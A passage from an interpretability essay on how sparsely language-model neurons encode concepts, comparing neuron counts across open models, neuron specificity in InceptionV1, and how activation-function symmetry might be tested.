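Other evidence concerns how many neurons a model needs for each piece of text. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to break responses into simpler parts. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of responses in their model's selected expert subnetworks, loss rose by 2.9%.

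That share varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compared 23 open models at the same increase in loss. The share of neurons that had to remain active fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. A small share can therefore still leave many neurons to understand. The comparison does not test activation symmetry, because the GELU in Gemma 3's gates and the SiLU in Qwen3's are both a straight line plus an even function, and the two families differ in many other ways.

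### A single job can be broad or narrow

None of these definitions separates a neuron that responds to a whole class from one that responds to only part of it. A neuron for ships and a neuron for the Titanic each represent a single concept. In the four-cluster task, a neuron that averages x1 and x2 and a neuron that detects only x1 would both count as clean.

Cammarata's essay on image models comes closer to this distinction. It describes retrained versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 that differ up to 300-fold in size. In smaller networks, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. A network's size can therefore affect how specific its neurons are. But InceptionV1 normally learns from ImageNet, whose labels already distinguish several kinds of car, so the more specific neurons may simply follow the labels.

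Language models have no class labels, but the next word can play a similar role. In that sense, John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel are two clusters with the same label, "John", and the Llama neuron promotes that word in both. A gated neuron can therefore promote the same word in different contexts, but one example is not enough to tell how common this is. Researchers could measure it by collecting many contexts for each word and checking whether the neurons that promote the word respond in all of them or only some.

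Testing the effect of symmetry would then require repeating this measurement in models that differ only in the activation function. Alleman and colleagues compared ReLU and Tanh in this way in convolutional networks, but reported only measures of whole layers. For gated language models, one could keep SiLU's shape near zero and make it level off at large positive inputs. If saturation on both sides has the same effect there as in small networks, more neurons should respond across all the contexts that share a next word.
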